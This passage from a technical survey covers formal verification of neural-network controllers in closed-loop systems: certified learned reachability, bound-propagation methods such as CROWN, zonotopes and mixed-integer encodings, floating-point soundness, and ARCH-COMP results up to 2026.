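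The guarantee also depends on how the test samples states. Uniform sampling puts few points near the boundary of a high-dimensional set, but a filter that intervenes only at the boundary lets the controller it filters take the plant there repeatedly. The failure rate can therefore be higher in use than in the test. If the plant has disturbances, each run tests only the simulated disturbance, which may not be the worst one.

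### Inequalities that must hold everywhere

A formal certificate for a trained value function needs certain inequalities to hold at every state and time in the region.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, proved such inequalities for a trained network. They require that *V* differ from *l* by at most ε₁ at the final time, and that the residual of an equivalent form of the equation never exceed ε₂ in size. An error in the rate of change can build up only over the time that remains, so the true value function must satisfy

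|*V*(*x*, *t*) − *V*_true(*x*, *t*)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(*T* − *t*).

This supplies the margin that a grid solution lacks: every state where *V* exceeds the right-hand side is guaranteed to be safe.

Solanki and colleagues check the inequalities with an SMT solver, a program that searches symbolically for values that satisfy a formula. They use it to search for a state and time that break one of the bounds. If it finds one, they train the network further on nearby points and run the solver again. If it proves that none exists, the bounds hold throughout the region. The formula contains the network, its derivatives and the plant's equations, and problems of this kind are undecidable in general. Solanki and colleagues keep the network small by feeding it powers of the inputs, such as *x*², as well as the inputs themselves.

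Their worked example is a double integrator, an object whose acceleration is the control. Its two state variables are position and velocity, and the horizon is one time unit. The accompanying software includes more examples, including a pursuit game. To their knowledge, this was the first method to give sound guarantees for learned reachable sets of continuous systems.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, aim for a weaker property that is still enough for safety. Their network need not match *V*_true as long as it never exceeds it, because it then labels no unsafe state as safe. A function with this property is a subsolution if it satisfies two inequalities at every state and time:

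*V* ≤ *l* and ∂*V*/∂*t* + *H* ≥ 0.

The second inequality requires that the rate of change of *V* never be negative under the best action and the worst disturbance, so the controller can always keep *V* from falling. If *V* starts above zero, the controller can keep it there, and *l* also stays above zero because it is at least as large as *V*.

The first inequality holds automatically, because ConDR computes *V* by subtracting a positive quantity from *l*. For the second, training penalises any state where the rate falls below a small positive margin ε. Another term stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this modified problem is a subsolution and lies within ε times the remaining time of *V*_true. Their proof does not cover the trained network, which only approximates that solution.

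Nobody has verified the second inequality everywhere for these networks, and it fails at some sampled points. Givens and colleagues tested systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 variables, the largest a quadrotor, and sampled 200,000 pairs of state and time for each. Between 1 and 3 per cent of the samples violated a subsolution inequality, compared with 25 to 52 per cent for DeepReach and another learned method. If no violation in the whole region were known to exceed δ, raising the safety threshold by δ*T* would restore the guarantee. Sampling gives a δ that holds over 99 per cent of the region with 99.9 per cent confidence, so the corrected set is again only statistically safe.

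In the six-variable chase, Givens and colleagues used a learned adversary as the pursuer and started each run from a state that was safe according to the reference solution. Collisions still occurred in 7.8 per cent of runs with ConDR's filter, compared with 9.8 per cent with DeepReach's and 16 per cent with no filter.

Contract2Reach has a different kind of convergence proof. It divides the horizon into time slices and solves each one by repeating an update that shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by a factor β < 1. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact scheme converges to the true *V* as its time and space steps shrink to zero. For a network, they cite a general theorem: if the update is wrong by at most δ at every state, and the chosen action is at most ε worse than the best one, then the eventual error in a slice is at most (ε + 2βδ)/(1 − β)². With equal time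 and space steps, β is one half and the bound is 4(ε + δ). If the space step shrinks faster than the time step, β approaches one and the bound grows without limit. The bounds δ and ε must hold at every state, but the tests of the trained networks cover only samples and slices.

A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change with distance, can extend a check from one state to its neighbours. If an inequality holds at a state with slack *s*, and its terms change by at most *L* per unit of distance, it also holds everywhere within *s*/*L* of that state. The number of checks needed to cover a whole region this way grows exponentially with the dimension, much as it does with a grid. Givens and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Li, Lee and colleagues, which uses a Lipschitz-continuous value function, among those that can bound a trained network's error, but object that these methods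 enlarge the unsafe set by the size of the worst violation without changing the training that caused it.

### Dimensions learned and dimensions proved

The table lists both series by date. The fourth column gives the largest single plant, excluding groups and copies, and the last column counts only inequalities proved over a whole region.

| Year | Source | Dimensions learned | Largest single coupled plant | Dimensions formally proved |
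|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bansal and Tomlin | 10 | 5 | None |
| 2025 | Solanki and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | Feng and colleagues (guided by model predictive control) | 40 | 13 | None |
| 2026 | Feng and colleagues (gradient-free) | 80 | 13 | None |
| 2026 | Givens and colleagues | 13 | 13 | None |
| 2026 | Lee and colleagues | 40 | 13 | None |

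## How a neural controller is bounded together with its plant

Forward reachability follows only the states that the closed loop can reach from one initial set, whereas a grid or a learned value function covers the whole state space, including regions the loop never visits. Because it needs no grid, it can handle plants with twelve state variables. But it has to account for the network at every control step, so larger networks and longer horizons make the analysis harder.

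For each control step, the tool starts with a simple set, such as a box, that contains every state the loop can be in. It computes bounds on the network's output over that set. It then propagates the states and actions together through the plant's equations and encloses the result in a new set, which is the starting set for the next step. The hard part is keeping these over-approximations small.

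### A loop with one state variable

A simple example is a controller with two ReLU neurons, *u* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*). The first neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive, the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise, so *u* = *x*. The plant is *x*′ = *x* − 0.5*u*, where *x*′ is the next state, so each step halves *x*. If *x* starts in [−1, 1], the true set of next states is [−0.5, 0.5], and after ten steps it is about [−0.001, 0.001].

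Interval arithmetic keeps only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both neurons output values in [0, 1], so *u* lies in [−1, 1], and the plant equation gives

*x*′ ∈ [−1, 1] − 0.5 × [−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5].

The loop could reach 1.5 only if *x* = 1 and *u* = −1 at the same time, but at *x* = 1 the controller outputs 1. Because the intervals don't record which action goes with which state, the computed set grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten, although the real loop is stable.

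Linear bounds keep *x* as a variable. Over [−1, 1], ReLU(*x*) lies below the straight line between its end values, 0.5*x* + 0.5, and above the line 0.5*x*. In the same way, ReLU(−*x*) lies between −0.5*x* and −0.5*x* + 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives

*x* − 0.5 ≤ *u* ≤ *x* + 0.5, and therefore 0.5*x* − 0.25 ≤ *x*′ ≤ 0.5*x* + 0.25.

If *x* starts in [−1, 1], the computed set is [−0.75, 0.75] after one step and about ±0.06 after ten. It shrinks enough to show that the loop settles, but the overestimate compounds. The computed set is 1.5 times as wide as the true set after one step and 58 times as wide after ten.

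A third option is to split the starting set at zero. On [0, 1] the first neuron is always active and the second never is, so the controller is exactly *u* = *x* and the linear bounds give [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0], and the union of the two is the true set. The split helps interval bounds much less. They are [−0.5, 1] on the positive half and [−1, 0.5] on the negative half, because they are still computed as if *x* and *u* were unrelated, even though the split fixes which neuron is active.

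| Method, with a new box at every step | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±58 |
| Intervals, split at zero | ±1 | ±1 |
| Linear bounds | ±0.75 | ±0.06 |
| Linear bounds, split at zero | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

### Linear bounds for a whole network

CROWN, the method underlying the verifier α,β-CROWN, extends this calculation to networks of many layers. It writes an output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It then replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight, which leaves a weighted sum of the layer before. Repeating this back to the inputs produces a linear bound *w* · *x* + *b*. Over a box with centre *c* and half-widths *ε*ᵢ, the smallest value of that bound is

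*w* · *c* + *b* − Σ |*w*ᵢ| *ε*ᵢ,

so the tool can read it off without a search. The whole pass consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors, and an extra state variable adds only one coefficient to each bound.

A ReLU's values at the ends of its input interval fix its upper line, but its lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. In the worked loop, slope 0 gives [−1, 1], which never shrinks. Slope 0.5 gives [−0.75, 0.75], and slope 1 happens to give the exact answer. Akinwande and colleagues explain that every such slope yields a valid bound, so the α-CROWN refinement can search for the best slopes by gradient descent. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually give bounds wider than the true range, because straight lines cannot match the bend in a ReLU.

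### Zonotopes, Taylor models and exact encodings

A box needs only two numbers per state variable, but it cannot represent relationships between variables, such as two rising together. Tools use several kinds of sets that can, but these require more computation as the system grows.

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own weight between −1 and 1. Linear operations on zonotopes are exact. In the worked loop, the starting set is *x* = ξ₁, and after one step it becomes 0.5ξ₁ − 0.125ξ₂ + 0.125ξ₃, where ξ₂ and ξ₃ stand for the approximation errors of the two neurons. The resulting range is ±0.75, the same as with linear bounds. Every neuron whose input can take either sign adds a generator at every step, so ten steps of this two-neuron controller bring the total to 21. Tools merge generators to limit computation, but each merge enlarges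 the set.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the weights, such as ξ₁ξ₂, so they can describe curved sets. A Taylor model has a similar aim. It expresses each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains all the errors. For the worked loop, a quadratic approximation of the ReLU gives

ReLU(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.5*x*² + 0.0625 ± 0.0625.

The squared terms of the two neurons cancel, which leaves *x*′ = 0.5*x* ± 0.0625 and a next set of ±0.5625, closer to the true set than ±0.75. However, the number of coefficients grows quickly with dimension. A cubic polynomial has 35 in four variables and 455 in twelve, and the tool needs one polynomial for every state variable. CORA, a tool based on polynomial zonotopes, failed on two of the larger competition problems, which Akinwande and colleagues attribute to this kind of growth with both state dimension and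 network size.

Mixed-integer encodings avoid approximating the ReLU at all. Suppose that a neuron's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *h*. Its output *y* equals ReLU(*z*) exactly when some δ, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *h*δ and *y* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − δ).

These conditions force *y* = *z* when δ = 1 and *y* = 0 when δ = 0. An optimisation program then finds the largest and smallest values of each next-state variable subject to all the conditions. These bounds are exact for a linear plant. If the plant is nonlinear, the tool first encloses each nonlinear term between piecewise-linear surfaces. The encoding cannot represent controllers with smooth activations such as tanh, and each additional δ doubles the computation in the worst case.

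Hybrid zonotopes bring the same idea to set propagation by adding generators whose weights can only be −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them to compute exact reachable sets when both the controller and the plant model are ReLU networks with memory. The user can reduce computation, with some loss of accuracy, by limiting the number of these binary generators. The method ranks the undecided neurons by the area of the triangle between the ReLU and the line bounding it from above, and approximates enough of them to stay within the limit.

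### Lost correlations

The interval calculation failed because it lost the correlation between state and action within one step. Boxes also lose correlations between state variables, even without a network. Suppose a plant with two state variables starts in a square set and rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect, and vehicles are prone to it because their direction of travel turns with their heading.

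The remedy, called symbolic reachability, is to express each later state in terms of the starting state. Drawing a new box at every step is called concrete reachability. In the rotation example, the symbolic calculation has no error. But a formula for the state after *k* steps contains *k* copies of the network and the plant, so the calculation grows with the number of steps. Many tools compromise by calculating symbolically for a few steps, drawing a box and starting again. This still loses any correlation that matters for longer than those few steps.

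### Undecided neurons

A ReLU neuron makes bounding harder only while it is undecided, meaning that its input can take either sign within the set. With *k* undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ sign combinations, and the controller is linear within each. In the worked loop, the two neurons' inputs always have opposite signs, so only two of the four combinations occur.

Unrolling the loop multiplies the number of possible combinations, because a neuron can be undecided at some steps and decided at others. A proof for the competition quadrotor covers 9,600 neuron evaluations. If one in a hundred were undecided, there would be up to 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that exact verification is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, and that the worst-case amount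 of computation depends on the number of nonlinearities. No known algorithm avoids exponential time on all such problems.

Branch-and-bound is designed to settle most combinations without listing them. The tool computes linear bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it picks an undecided neuron, makes one subproblem for each sign of its input, and computes bounds for both. A graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

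A simple version of this leaves the bounds looser than necessary. In the worked loop, if the first neuron's input is assumed to satisfy *x* ≥ 0, then ReLU(*x*) = *x*. With the linear bounds kept for the second neuron, the lower bound on *x*′ becomes 0.25*x*. CROWN still minimises this over the whole box [−1, 1] and gets −0.25, because the assumption makes the first neuron linear but doesn't narrow the range of *x*. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple β of the assumed quantity from the bound. For any β ≥ 0, 0.25*x* − β*x* is still a valid lower bound wherever *x* ≥ 0, because it is no larger than 0.25*x* there. With β = 0.25 it is zero everywhere, which raises the lower bound from −0.25 to the correct value of 0. In larger networks the tool adjusts β and the slopes together.

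### Splitting the initial set

A tool can also split the initial set into smaller boxes and verify each one separately. Smaller boxes leave fewer neurons undecided and reduce the error from ignoring correlations, so even interval bounds become accurate once the boxes are small enough. In the example loop, boxes of width *w* give an interval bound of ±(0.5 + 0.5*w*), which is ±0.505 for 200 boxes of width 0.01.

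Each additional uncertain variable multiplies the number of pieces, so cutting six variables into 200 parts each would produce 64 trillion boxes. JuliaReach verified the competition quadrotor only from an initial set a hundred times narrower than the full one in each of its six uncertain variables. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, separate proofs. The exponent is the number of uncertain variables, not the state dimension, because variables that start at an exact value need no cuts.

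Tools reduce the number of pieces by splitting only where the bounds are loose, and along the variable that affects the bounds most. Akinwande and colleagues' branch-and-bound tool, CLIPPER, can also split the set of states at a later step. These choices can save a lot of computation on a particular problem, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Networks trained to be easy to bound

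Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. On [−1, 1], the controller *u* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − 1 equals *x*. Its single neuron receives an input between 0 and 2, where ReLU is linear, so linear bounds give the exact next set at every step without splitting.

Training can favour networks of this kind. Bound propagation is a sequence of differentiable operations, so the training loss can penalise the width of the computed bounds or the number of undecided neurons. Gradient descent then tightens the bounds while the network learns its task. The benefit compounds over the horizon, as the error does, because a tighter set after one step leaves fewer undecided neurons at the next.

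A ReLU network with no undecided neurons over a region is linear throughout that region, and a linear controller may perform poorly there. Too strong a penalty therefore makes the proof easier but worsens the controller's performance.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Like the grid methods, backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds which earlier states could lead to them. Suppose the states from 0.6 to 0.8 are unsafe in the worked example. The forward linear bounds give [−0.75, 0.75], which overlaps the unsafe states, so the forward proof is inconclusive.

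We can now work backwards from the unsafe interval, assuming only that the previous state was in [−2, 2]. The linear bounds over that wider range are *x*′ = 0.5*x* ± 0.5, so only states between 0.2 and 2 could lead to the unsafe interval. The state *x* is always positive in this smaller range, so both neurons are decided and a second pass gives the exact answer, [1.2, 1.6]. No starting state lies there, so the first step is safe.

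*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) applies this repeated narrowing to nonlinear plants, using mixed-integer encodings of the network and the plant. On a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation, narrowing cut the volume of the backward set by a factor of about 200.

FABRIC computes reachable sets forward for at least three quarters of the horizon and backward for the rest. An over-approximation of the states that *may* reach the unsafe region is enough to prove safety. The loop is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe region and the last of them also avoids every backward set. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires the states that *must* reach it under every allowed disturbance. An over-approximation of these states would be unsound because it could include states that miss the goal, so FABRIC searches for a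 box inside the true set and confirms by a forward calculation that every state in the box reaches the goal.

Finding such a box gets harder as the dimension rises. In the six-variable problem, an earlier method, BURNS, drew up to 50 million samples, equivalent to a grid with only about 19 points per axis, and had trouble finding any suitable point. FABRIC samples only within the over-approximated backward set, which is much smaller.

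Combining forward and backward analysis, as FABRIC does, saves time on only some plants. For a four-variable unicycle with a 1,000-neuron controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC took 793 seconds for the safety and goal proofs together. On the six-variable problem, FABRIC took up to twice as long as forward analysis, and on an easy four-variable problem, the backward steps took far more time than they saved.

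### What rounding does to a proof

All of these calculations treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations and the precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Rounding can also break basic properties of a function. In exact arithmetic, the activation SoftSign, *x*/(|*x*| + 1), never decreases as *x* increases, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 at *x* = 15 and slightly less at *x* = 15.000003.

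Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding enters a proof in two places, one of which is the verifier's own arithmetic. A careful tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or computes with exact fractions. Tools that rely on general optimisation software are harder to trust because, as Szász and colleagues warn, the software's heuristics can break soundness.

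The other is the network as it runs on the controller's hardware, and exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help with that. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions to guarantee that an image classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance. For three ordinary 32-bit networks, he found pairs of inputs that broke the guarantee at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the distances for the same networks rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. His search found no failures in these networks at the distances people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3. The rounding errors were small compared with the margins, but the certifier does not check this.

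Murray solves this by bounding the largest difference between the real-number and floating-point outputs and requiring that much extra margin. The same approach works for a closed loop if the designer treats the rounding error as a disturbance on the action. In the worked loop, an error of at most η in each action shifts the next state by at most 0.5η. Each later step halves the earlier shifts, so the total never exceeds η. An unstable plant would amplify them instead. If a controller picks from a list of actions, rounding could also make it choose a different one when two scores are nearly equal.

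The bound on the rounding error must hold for the deployed program. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound under those conditions. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is easier to bound.

Verifying the program code directly would cover a fixed order of operations, but current tools are far from doing this at scale. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. A closed-loop proof therefore usually certifies the real-number model of the network, and it extends to the deployed controller only if the proof's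 margin exceeds the rounding error.

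## The largest closed loops verified, 2018 to 2026

Since 2019, developers of verification tools have run them on a shared set of closed-loop problems at ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition with a category for neural network controllers. The proofs in that category cover finite horizons. The largest plant that any tool has verified there from the full initial set is a 12-variable quadrotor, whose controller has 192 hidden neurons. The largest network, which the tool Sherlock verified in 2019, has 500 hidden neurons and steers a unicycle, a simple car model with four state variables. Since that year, the largest verified plant has grown from six variables to twelve, but the largest verified network has stayed the same size.

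### Three early tools

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the three tools that took part in the first year: Sherlock, Verisig (which dates from 2018) and NNV. Each handles the network in its own way and uses an existing reachability program for the plant. Sherlock and Verisig use Flow*, which is based on Taylor models, and NNV uses CORA.

Over the current set of states, Sherlock fits a low-degree polynomial to the network's output and computes a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two. Flow* then uses this short polynomial and the error bound in place of the network, whatever the network's size. For the unicycle, a quadratic polynomial matched the 500-neuron network to within 0.03. A quadratic in four variables has 15 coefficients, so 30 coefficients and an error bound replace a network with two outputs. The proof took 329 seconds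 on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i5, and Flow* used 97 per cent of that time.

The neuron count was a poor guide to how long the polynomial step took. Another 2019 problem also had a 500-neuron controller, with layers of 300 and 200 neurons, and a plant with three state variables. Sherlock verified it in 41 seconds and spent 96 per cent of that time on the network, or about 10 seconds per control step, compared with 0.1 seconds for the unicycle. This problem's network has a second hidden layer, and its starting ranges are two to ten times as wide as the unicycle's.

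Verisig turns the network into part of the plant. It relies on a property of the sigmoid activation, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). For a fixed input *z*, the function *g*(*t*) = σ(*tz*) satisfies

*g*′ = *z* *g*(1 − *g*), with *g*(0) = ½,

and at *t* = 1 it equals σ(*z*). Verisig can therefore evaluate a layer of neurons by running this differential equation for one unit of artificial time, and Flow* needs no separate method for networks. The same approach works for the tanh activation, but Verisig did not support ReLU.

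NNV propagates star sets, which can represent the output of a ReLU layer exactly. In 2019 it computed reachable sets for the cruise-control problem and for TORA, a spring-mounted cart that a rotating weight must steady. The TORA controller has 300 neurons. NNV had no result for the unicycle because its competition version accepted only one control input. CORA ran out of memory on the three-variable problem.

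Cruise control had the largest plant that year, with six variables. Sherlock needed only a linear approximation of the network, accurate to 0.12. It verified the full starting range by splitting the lead car's 20 metres into shorter intervals.

### How the problem set changed

Johnson (2020) reports that the competition had seven problems and four tools in its second year. One of the new tools, ReachNN*, approximates the network with Bernstein polynomials. Another, OVERT, encloses the plant's nonlinear terms between piecewise-linear bounds and uses a mixed-integer encoding for the whole loop. The 12-variable airplane comes from a collection of examples for that year's competition, so test plants of this size have been available for six years.

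In 2022, CORA entered ARCH-COMP as a standalone tool, and POLAR entered for the first time. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists ten problems and describes the results as far better than in earlier years. By 2024 there were 12 problems, and the organisers have kept the same 12 since.

The largest network had 500 neurons in 2019 and has only 512 now. Some of the original problems became easier or disappeared. The 2019 set included cruise-control networks with seven and ten hidden layers, but only the five-layer version remains. The three-variable problem with a 500-neuron network is also gone. The TORA specification originally required the state to stay between −1 and 1, and now allows −2 to 2.

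Recent progress has mostly been in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the returning tools verified only one more instance than in 2024. CORA verified that instance, so CROWN-Reach, which verified the quadrotor in 2025, must already have done so in 2024. The verified, falsified and unknown instances were essentially the same in 2026. JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several problems after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. For example, the time it took to complete its proof for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

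NNV last took part in 2025. It verified the single pendulum in 99 seconds after dividing the initial set into 1,400 pieces, while CROWN-Reach took 0.6 seconds on the same server. NNV produced no result for the unicycle, the quadrotor or the attitude of a rigid body, because its over-approximations were too wide.

### Results in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on one server with a 64-core processor. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table covers nine of the 12 problems and the three tools that model sample-and-hold control. A time in seconds means the tool verified the problem from the full initial set.

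| Problem | States | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| TORA, reach a goal (tanh network) | 4 | 60 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| TORA, stay within limits | 4 | 300 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
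| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 20 | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The unicycle problem has the same network size, initial set, goal and horizon as in 2019. Three tools now verify it in 7 to 11 seconds, compared with 329 seconds for Sherlock, although part of the speedup comes from a faster computer.

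#### The quadrotor

The quadrotor has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its starting altitude can be anywhere in a range 0.8 wide, so the controller has to shrink that range to less than a sixth of its initial width. A proof succeeds only if the over-approximation shrinks almost as much.

CORA did this in 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long and split the initial set into 1,024 boxes, cutting each of the three position ranges into eight parts and one velocity range into two. Position does not appear on the right-hand side of the quadrotor's equations of motion, so narrower position ranges can help only through the network, which takes all 12 variables as inputs. This suggests that CROWN-Reach's main difficulty was bounding the network's response to position.

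JuliaReach's proof, from the much narrower ranges described earlier, covers a far smaller part of the problem than the other two.

#### The airplane

The airplane also has 12 state variables, and its network is slightly larger than the quadrotor's. But its controller violates the specification, and one failing initial state is enough to show that. JuliaReach started with every variable at its highest initial value, and the airplane left its allowed lateral range within seven control steps. CORA and JuliaReach both enclose the failing run in a reachable set, because rounding can make an ordinary simulation wrong.

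Such a result is rigorous, but it is weak evidence of how large a system a tool can verify, because following the system from a single initial state avoids most of the over-approximation that makes proofs hard. These results don't show whether any tool could verify a safe airplane controller from the same initial set, in which six variables each range from 0 to 1.

#### Spacecraft docking

Docking has the largest network in the competition and has stayed unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its speed limit:

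speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The nearest starting position is 70 units away along each axis, or 99 units in a straight line, so the speed limit there is 0.403. The fastest allowed starting speed is 0.28 along each axis, or 0.396 overall. The initial set therefore comes within 2 per cent of the limit before the controller acts, and even a small overestimate of the reachable speeds makes a proof fail.

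JuliaReach verified the problem after halving the starting velocity ranges. This lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198, about half the limit, but left the network, plant and starting positions unchanged. A tool can therefore handle both the 512-neuron network and the nonlinear limit when there is more margin. On the full set of starting states, CORA also had the problem that its reachable set grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, even though simulated runs looked stable.

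#### Training for verification

The navigation problem was designed to measure how much the training method affects verification. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal six seconds later. Its two controllers have the same layers, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method that updated the weights using whole sets of nearby states.

CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds. The standard one took 412 seconds, about 180 times as long, because CORA had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the set-trained controller and 640 for the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. The two networks were the same size, so the gain came from the change in training. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, so it does not show how large the gain would be elsewhere.

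#### Frequent control steps and multiple networks

A cart-pole problem has the most control steps. The network acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 steps. No tool verified the full initial set. CORA verified a smaller set in 227 seconds, with each range reduced to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the tools failed on the full set because the control steps are frequent and each one can add to the over-approximation.

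The double pendulum has four state variables and two controllers with different specifications. CROWN-Reach verified one controller after splitting its initial set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach did so with 72, but CORA could not verify it. All three tools showed that the other controller violates its limits.

VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot on avoiding another aircraft, has nine networks of 100 neurons each. The previous advisory determines which network runs next. Only one is active at a time, so the total of 900 neurons overstates the difficulty of verification. The initial set is also small, with an altitude range of 4 feet and a fixed climb rate for each test. CORA and CROWN-Reach each finished every VerticalCAS test in under half a second.

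The VerticalCAS results are narrower than the specification, which requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose. The tools checked only two strategies, choosing the middle acceleration at every step or choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The second strategy may not be the worst case over ten steps, because a different acceleration could lead to a different advisory later. The system was safe for two of four initial climb rates with the middle acceleration and for one with the other strategy.

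#### A different model of control

The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously, so its results apply to a different closed loop. It verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds and the two TORA goal problems in 0.04 seconds each. It needed 33 seconds and 225 pieces for the set-trained navigation controller.

The immrax result for attitude control is unclear. The results table in the 2026 report lists a violation, but the text describes the problem as verified. In the 2025 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that immrax found counterexamples. The other three tools verified the sample-and-hold version, and a violation under continuous control would not contradict their results.

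### The same problems in discrete time

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on a discretised version of the competition. They replaced the plant's continuous motion between network readings with one Euler step, which moves the state in a straight line at its current rate of change. They selected nine of the competition's systems, which give 12 instances because some have more than one controller.

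Four of those instances violate their specifications. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight but failed to certify the quadrotor and docking instances. The only evidence that these two meet their specifications is that random sampling found no violation. None of the five other tools in the comparison certified either one.

CORA verified the continuous quadrotor in 33 seconds in the competition, but its result on the discretised quadrotor was inconclusive. The two results are consistent because these are different plants, and a proof for one does not carry over to the other. The property may still be true of the discretised quadrotor, since an inconclusive result does not disprove it.

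An Euler step can change the TORA plant substantially. Without control, the cart's position *x*₁ and velocity *x*₂ follow *x*₁′ = *x*₂ and *x*₂′ = −*x*₁, so the state moves in a circle. An Euler step of length δ follows the tangent instead, which multiplies the state's distance from the centre by √(1 + δ²). With δ = 0.5, the distance grows by a factor of 1.12 per step and triples after ten steps. This probably explains why the two TORA controllers that must reach a goal fail in discrete time, although all four competition tools verified them in continuous time.

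The same calculation raises a problem with one of CLIPPER's six certificates. The remaining TORA controller has to keep the cart between −2 and 2, and Akinwande and colleagues give its step as δ = 1. The rotating weight can change *x*₂ by at most 0.1 per step. From the most favourable starting point, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = −0.6, three steps give

*x*₁ ≤ −2.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −2.1.

The cart therefore leaves the allowed range whatever the network outputs. Five tools, including CLIPPER and CORA, are reported to have certified this instance, so the experiments may have used a finer step than the paper states. Excluding TORA, CLIPPER has five certificates, the largest for plants with six variables and for the 500-neuron unicycle.

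#### What limited each tool

CLIPPER builds on the plant enclosures used by two older mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, but is much faster. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 for OvertPoly and 16,348 for OVERTVerify. The older tools support only ReLU networks, so they cannot handle seven of the 12 instances. The airplane has a ReLU network, but its 12 state variables and six control inputs make the encoding too large for either older tool. CLIPPER computed a reachable set for the airplane in 15 seconds.

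CORA remained faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the direction of travel rotates. CLIPPER stores each reachable set as a box, and Akinwande and colleagues think the resulting wrapping effect is probably why it was slower.

Comparisons with the converted tools need some caution, because settings tuned for continuous motion may not suit an Euler step. CORA verified attitude control in 5 seconds in the competition but returned no answer in discrete time, and the same happened to CROWN-Reach on cruise control. Akinwande and colleagues checked every tool's settings against the competition settings, and they had to change CROWN-Reach's source code so that it would run in discrete time.

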